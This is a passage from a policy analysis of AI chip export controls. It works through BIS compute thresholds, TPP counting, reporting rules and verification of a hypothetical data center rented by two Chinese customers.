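A third method grouped chips by owner. Cloud companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centers abroad. Those authorised could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a list of approved countries. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations shows that BIS measured this share in aggregate TPP and included the chips of all parent and subsidiary companies. The choice of unit could determine whether a company met the limit. A company with 750 GB200 racks in approved countries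 and 250 GB300 racks elsewhere would have exactly 25 percent of its chips elsewhere, but 33 percent of its TPP.

| Limit | Chips added together | Largest number of GB200 racks |
|---|---|---:|
| Small orders, 26.9 million TPP | One recipient's deliveries in a calendar year | 9 |
| National allocation, 790 million TPP | Licensed exports to one country | 274 |
| Location limit, 25 percent | Everything a group of companies owns | Depends on the company's size |
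| Remote-access rule, 12 million TPP | Chips available to restricted companies at one or more linked sites | 4 |

Recipients and countries are easier to identify than links between data centers, because they appear on shipping documents. But neither shows who uses the chips after delivery. A recipient in Malaysia with nine racks could have rented all of them to a Chinese company without affecting any of the three older totals. The new rule deals with this problem more directly, but its counts depend on contracts and network software.

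### Reports on shipments

The November rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers these countries likely places for companies to divert chips to prohibited users. Suppliers don't need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has headquarters in the United States, but they must report such shipments to BIS every month. Katten gives the deadline as the first business day of the month after each transaction.

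WilmerHale says the reports require "detailed product information", and neither firm mentions a unit. The rule would work with any unit if the report identifies the product precisely. "Four GB200 NVL72 racks", "72 GB200 compute trays" and "288 GB200 GPUs" can all describe the same shipment, and BIS can calculate 11.52 million TPP from each. "100 GB300s" would be as ambiguous as the "1,000 GB300s" in the draft rule of early 2026. A report that listed the product, the number of chips in it and the TPP of each chip would avoid this ambiguity.

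These reports record deliveries, so they can't show whether a data center exceeds the limit on remote access. An American cloud company could receive 20 GB200 racks in Malaysia without a licence and then rent five of them to a Chinese company. The rental would need a licence, because the remote-access rule has no exception for data centers that American companies operate.

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. It is unclear from the brief account whether "GPU" means a chip, a board or a complete server. Officials would need to know this to compare the disclosures with BIS records, since American suppliers may report the same deliveries to BIS. If a supplier reported ten racks and the data center disclosed 720 GPUs, the records would match, but only an official who knew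 that both referred to the GB200 NVL72 could tell.

Figures on power use would provide a rough check that doesn't depend on how anyone defines a GPU. By the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. If a data center reported 1,000 H100s but drew 10 megawatts, its operator would have to explain the gap. The operator may have counted each eight-GPU server as one GPU, or most of the electricity may go to other computers. Power use doesn't show who the customers are, so officials would still need the operator's contracts to find out how much of the hardware counts toward the 12 million.

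## Applying the thresholds to one installation

A hypothetical operator outside the United States has five GB200 NVL72 racks and 40 H100 servers with eight GPUs each, in two buildings. Customer A, a Chinese company, rents the four racks in the north building. Customer B, an unrelated Chinese company, rents the fifth rack and all the servers, which are in the south building. Each chip has a 400 Gbit/s network port, a 400 Gbit/s line joins the buildings, and the operator's software runs both buildings as one system.

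| Unit | Customer A | Customer B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor dies | 576 | 464 | 1,040 |
| Chips | 288 | 392 | 680 |
| Hosts | 72 | 58 | 130 |
| Scale-up domains | 4 | 41 | 45 |
| H100-equivalents, by TPP | 728 | 502 | 1,230 |
| TPP | 11.52 million | 7.94 million | 19.46 million |

Customer B has more chips and ten times as many domains, but Customer A has 59 percent of the computing power. B's forty servers together have a lower TPP than two of A's racks.

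### The result under each rule

The table below treats the two US cluster tests as if they were still in force and applied to this site. Speeds are for 16-bit operations without sparsity.

| Rule or proposal | Limit | This installation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | 10^20 operations per second | 1.2 × 10^18 | No report |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,230 | Covered |
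| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10^17 operations per second | 1.2 × 10^18 | Licence needed |
| Aguirre's first limit | 10^18 operations per second | 1.2 × 10^18 | Above, if the line counts as "high-speed" |
| November 2026 rule, customers separate | 12 million TPP | 11.52 million and 7.94 million | No licence |
| November 2026 rule, customers combined | 12 million TPP | 19.46 million | Licence needed |
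| Older US control on chips "for an entity" | 50 percent of one site's computing power | A has 59 percent | Licence probably needed for A |

Under the US cluster tests, the installation reaches only 1.2 percent of the limit, and it would stay below 9 percent even at the highest sparse speeds. It clearly exceeds the MIRI limit, however.

Aguirre's limit is much closer, and the result depends on both the number format and the line between the buildings:

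| Operations per second | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| North building | 7.2 × 10^17 | 1.44 × 10^18 |
| South building | 5.0 × 10^17 | 9.93 × 10^17 |
| Both | 1.22 × 10^18 | 2.43 × 10^18 |

At 16 bits, the buildings exceed 10^18 only when counted together. At 8 bits, the north building exceeds it alone, and the south building would too with one more H100 server.

The EU and California training-compute thresholds don't apply to hardware, but Customer A could cross the EU threshold in 161 days by training on its four racks at half their 8-bit speed.

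Under the November rule, the result depends on where the hardware is and on whether BIS adds unrelated customers together, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers unresolved. National Law Review points out that the rule restricts exports and transfers within foreign countries, so its text doesn't cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States. The same two customers could therefore rent the same hardware in Ohio without triggering the rule.

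An operator who checks only the 12 million limit could overlook the older control, under which BIS looks for a restricted company with more than half of a data center's "total compute". Company B has 58 percent of the chips, but company A has more than half of the TPP, which fits the word "compute" better than a chip count does. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as advising companies that have violated this control to submit a "voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable", so an operator might dispute that it has anything to disclose.

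### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | US cluster tests | MIRI | Aguirre, 16 bits | 12 million, separate | 12 million, combined | Customer with over 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below | Above | Above, if the line counts | Below | Above | A |
| Line slowed to 50 Gbit/s | Below | Above | Less likely to be above | Below | Above | A |
| Line and shared software removed | Below | Above | Below | Below | Below | A and B |
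| A rents everything | Below | Above | Above, if the line counts | Above | Above | A |
| GB300 racks instead of GB200 | Below | Above | Above, if the line counts | Above | Above | A |

Slowing the line to 50 Gbit/s would split the installation into two clusters under both US tests, but neither cluster is close to the 10^20 threshold. The buildings would still be connected under the MIRI draft, which requires more than 25 Gbit/s. The November rule has no minimum speed, so the buildings would also remain linked data centers as long as the operator ran them as one system.

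Separating the buildings completely would bring each below 12 million TPP, even counting both customers together. But each customer would then be the only user of its building, so the operator could need licences for both under the older control. If the fifth rack were in the north building, that building alone would provide the two customers with 14.4 million TPP.

If only one customer is restricted, it doesn't matter whether BIS adds customers together. If A rented everything, the operator would need a licence either way. If A were an unrestricted company, only B's 7.94 million TPP, 41 percent of the total, would count, and neither limit would apply.

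Replacing the GB200 racks with GB300 racks raises A's total to 17.28 million TPP, although the new racks are no faster at 8 or 16 bits. An operator would probably replace the racks one at a time, and the exact chip ratings then determine which replacement puts A over the limit. If a GB200 chip is rated at 40,000 TPP and a GB300 chip at 60,000, the first new rack puts A over the limit, at 12.96 million. National Law Review uses approximate ratings of 36,000 and 54,000, which put A at 11.66 million after the first replacement and over the limit only after the second.

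### Performance, chips and precision

The best unit for tracking shipments is the individual chip package, with a serial number. This unit stays the same when a manufacturer renames its products or quotes a different speed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, so a register could begin where most of these packages are made.

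However, a chip count is a poor limit on computing power. If the operator replaced its 320 H100s with 320 GB200 chips, the installation would still have 680 chips, but its TPP would rise from 19.46 million to 27.2 million.

TPP's drawbacks are that it depends on manufacturers' claims and takes more work to check. Regulators could reduce these problems by publishing an official rating for each product. Exporters could still use the formula for products too new to have one. The one-rack disagreement over A's upgrade would also disappear.

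A limit also needs a stated precision. TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest value, which is defensible in the November rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict both training and running advanced models. For a rule about training alone, a fixed 8-bit speed without sparsity would be more accurate at present, and it would leave A's total at 11.52 million after a switch to GB300 racks. Regulators would have to change the precision if developers began training at 4 bits.

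### Which chips to add together

The same installation produces very different totals depending on how a rule groups its chips:

| Group | Largest total, in TPP |
|---|---:|
| One scale-up domain | 2.88 million |
| One building | 11.52 million |
| One customer | 11.52 million |
| Connected cluster | 19.46 million |
| One owner | 19.46 million, plus any hardware elsewhere |

Adding up only the chips in one *scale-up domain* may suit a rule about serving large models. It is unsuitable for a limit on training, because the operator could install a thousand more racks and the largest total would remain 2.88 million.

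A *connected cluster* comes closer to the hardware someone could use for one training run. Owners can change the result by slowing a port, unless the rule counts the highest speed the equipment supports. But such a rule would include some hardware that its owner has separated for good reasons, such as security.

Counting all the chips at one *site* avoids disputes about how they are connected, and an inspector can check the total in one visit. Chips in the same place are also easy to connect later. But a building may house several companies that own their computers and share only the power supply. A small company could then exceed a limit because of its neighbours' chips, and a large one could stay under the limit by spreading its chips across several buildings.

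Grouping by *owner* solves that problem, and the AI Diffusion Rule's location limits provide a precedent. The overall limit is 25 percent, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations also shows a limit of 7 percent for any single country outside the approved list. But the owner is hard to identify. According to Mondaq, different parties can own the data center, guard it, own the computers, control access to the software and use the computing power. In the example, the owner may never run a model.

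A *customer* total is the most direct way to limit what a particular company can use, but it requires knowing who is behind each contract. According to National Law Review, the November rule calls for checks of direct and indirect ownership or control, partly to stop companies from avoiding it "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Resellers make this harder because the operator may know only the first company in the chain.

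These arguments suggest that a regulator should group chips differently for different aims. To find sites that could train large models, it should add up all the chips at a site and any sites connected to it, whoever rents them. Tenants can change within a day, so the 19.46 million TPP matters even though no customer can use all of it. To limit access, the regulator should add up what each customer and its affiliates can use across all linked sites. Combining unrelated customers would protect better against front companies, but it would restrict B's business because of A's contract.

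BIS has another way to deal with deliberately divided capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency can require a licence by informing a company that particular items present an unacceptable risk. This power could justify counting each customer's capacity separately, because officials could still intervene if several customers seemed to be acting together. It also makes the rule less predictable for honest operators.

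### A separate limit on memory

The five racks have about 67 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the forty servers have 25.6 terabytes. A limit of, say, 5 terabytes per scale-up domain would cover every rack and none of the servers.

Such a limit would catch machines with slow chips and a lot of memory, which TPP underrates. The argument against it is that an operator can split a model across several servers, usually with some loss of efficiency. B's servers together have nearly twice the memory of a GB200 rack, so leaving them out would be hard to justify if the aim were to prevent B from running a large model at all.

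A memory limit therefore suits only rules about serving many users efficiently. It should specify GPU memory, because every host also has its own main memory.

### Spares, part-time leases and upgrades

Suppose the operator keeps four spare GB200 trays for Customer A, with a total TPP of 640,000. If A can use them only in place of broken trays, its maximum stays at 11.52 million. If A can use them in addition to its four racks, it has 12.16 million and exceeds the limit. Under a limit on access, the contract and the software settings therefore determine whether spares count. A limit on what the owner holds should include spares from the start, because otherwise an owner could describe any amount of hardware as spare. This makes keeping spare parts slightly more expensive.

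Part-time leases need a similar decision. If B let A use its rack at weekends, A would have 14.4 million TPP on those days. The law could limit TPP multiplied by hours of use over a month, as well as the highest TPP at any moment. Smaller operators might find it a burden to keep the necessary records.

The law should also specify whether a customer has access to chips it has reserved but leaves idle. WilmerHale notes that the November rule doesn't define "remote access". Counting reserved chips seems better, because the customer can start using them without asking anyone.

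Upgrades should require a new calculation before the hardware arrives. If the operator waited until afterwards, A might already be using the first GB300 rack when the operator discovered that it needed a licence. Replacing a broken chip with another of the same rating could be exempt, to avoid paperwork for ordinary repairs. Under the November rule, suppliers that don't need a licence must still tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation, according to National Law Review. The operator therefore can't easily claim that it thought its obligations ended with the first delivery.

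### When to revise the number

Raising a limit automatically as chips become faster would protect small companies that replace aging hardware. But if the limit rose so that four new racks always fitted under it, A could replace its GB200 racks with Vera Rubin racks and have more than 40 million TPP, 3.5 times as much as now. Automatic increases would therefore defeat a rule meant to limit what A can train.

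A fixed number avoids this, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve and prices fall. Reviewing it at set dates is a reasonable compromise, especially if the law states its purpose. If that purpose were to keep a customer from performing 10^25 operations in less than five months, for example, reviewers could recalculate the limit when typical utilization changed.

Frequent reviews also create a problem for operators, who may sign leases lasting several years. Advance notice of each change and a transition period for existing contracts would reduce this problem. But a long transition would weaken the rule, because customers could sign large contracts just before the threshold fell.

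### A report that an inspector can check

A report on the example could begin with a short inventory:

| Building | Product | Units | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Customer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| North | GB200 NVL72 rack | 4 | 288 | 40,000 | 11,520,000 | A |
| South | GB200 NVL72 rack | 1 | 72 | 40,000 | 2,880,000 | B |
| South | Eight-GPU H100 server | 40 | 320 | 15,824 | 5,063,680 | B |
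| Total | | 45 | 680 | | 19,463,680 | |

To repeat the count under any of the rules above, an inspector would also need:

- the exact model and serial number of every chip, which rack or server it is in, and whether it is a spare or broken;
- the speed and bit length behind each TPP figure, with the manufacturer's document that supports them;
- the largest scale-up domain that the installed cables allow, and the current partitions;
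- the one-way speed of each chip's network port and of the line between the buildings, both as configured and at the maximum the equipment supports;
- each customer's ultimate parent, the dates of the lease and the largest number of chips the customer can use at once;
- whether a customer passes computing power or trained models on to someone else.

According to CustomsMobile, applicants for US export licences in August 2026 already had to state the total TPP of each item, but the regulations only encouraged them to include information supporting the calculation. Requiring that information would have revealed the different ratings for the GB200 and GB300.

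Under the November rule, suppliers must obtain information about how a data center screens its customers. Katten warns that if the data center refuses to provide it, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. So operators that want to keep buying American chips will need customer records anyway. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made products, so the inventory should include servers assembled outside the United States.

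The inspector could start by comparing the serial numbers with sales records and with a random sample of the chips in the buildings, then do the multiplication and the sums for each building, customer and cluster. Cables and switch settings show how the chips connect, and contracts and billing records show who can use them. If the totals differ from the report, the inspector can trace the difference to a particular product, line or customer.

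Research on verification supports keeping such an inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, of which seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how operators use their computing power. The researchers expect that governments could track new chips reliably because so few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation they cite, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total.

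An installation as small as the example could easily stay hidden if its operator didn't report it. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it would draw about 1.2 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above 10 megawatts. US export guidance from May 2025 also directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. An inspector would probably have to learn of the site from sales records, a supplier or an employee.

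Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do it:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep records of their work;
- devices that copy the data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- programs for whistleblowers;
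- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The paper is a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. It concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months, so 680 chips fall below its intended scale. Baker and colleagues expect that the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices will remain possible to evade until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep it secret.

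In the example, an inspector could confirm the 680 chips and the cables with ordinary equipment, but would have to rely mainly on documents and staff to establish that A isn't secretly using B's share. A meter might show that the south building is busy, but not who is using it. Detailed monitoring could show who is using it, but might also expose the customers' models and data. Baker and colleagues would reduce that risk with confidential analysis and strict limits on the monitoring devices. The count requires no access to models or data, so a regulator could begin with the inventory and demand more intrusive checks only for installations above a much higher limit.
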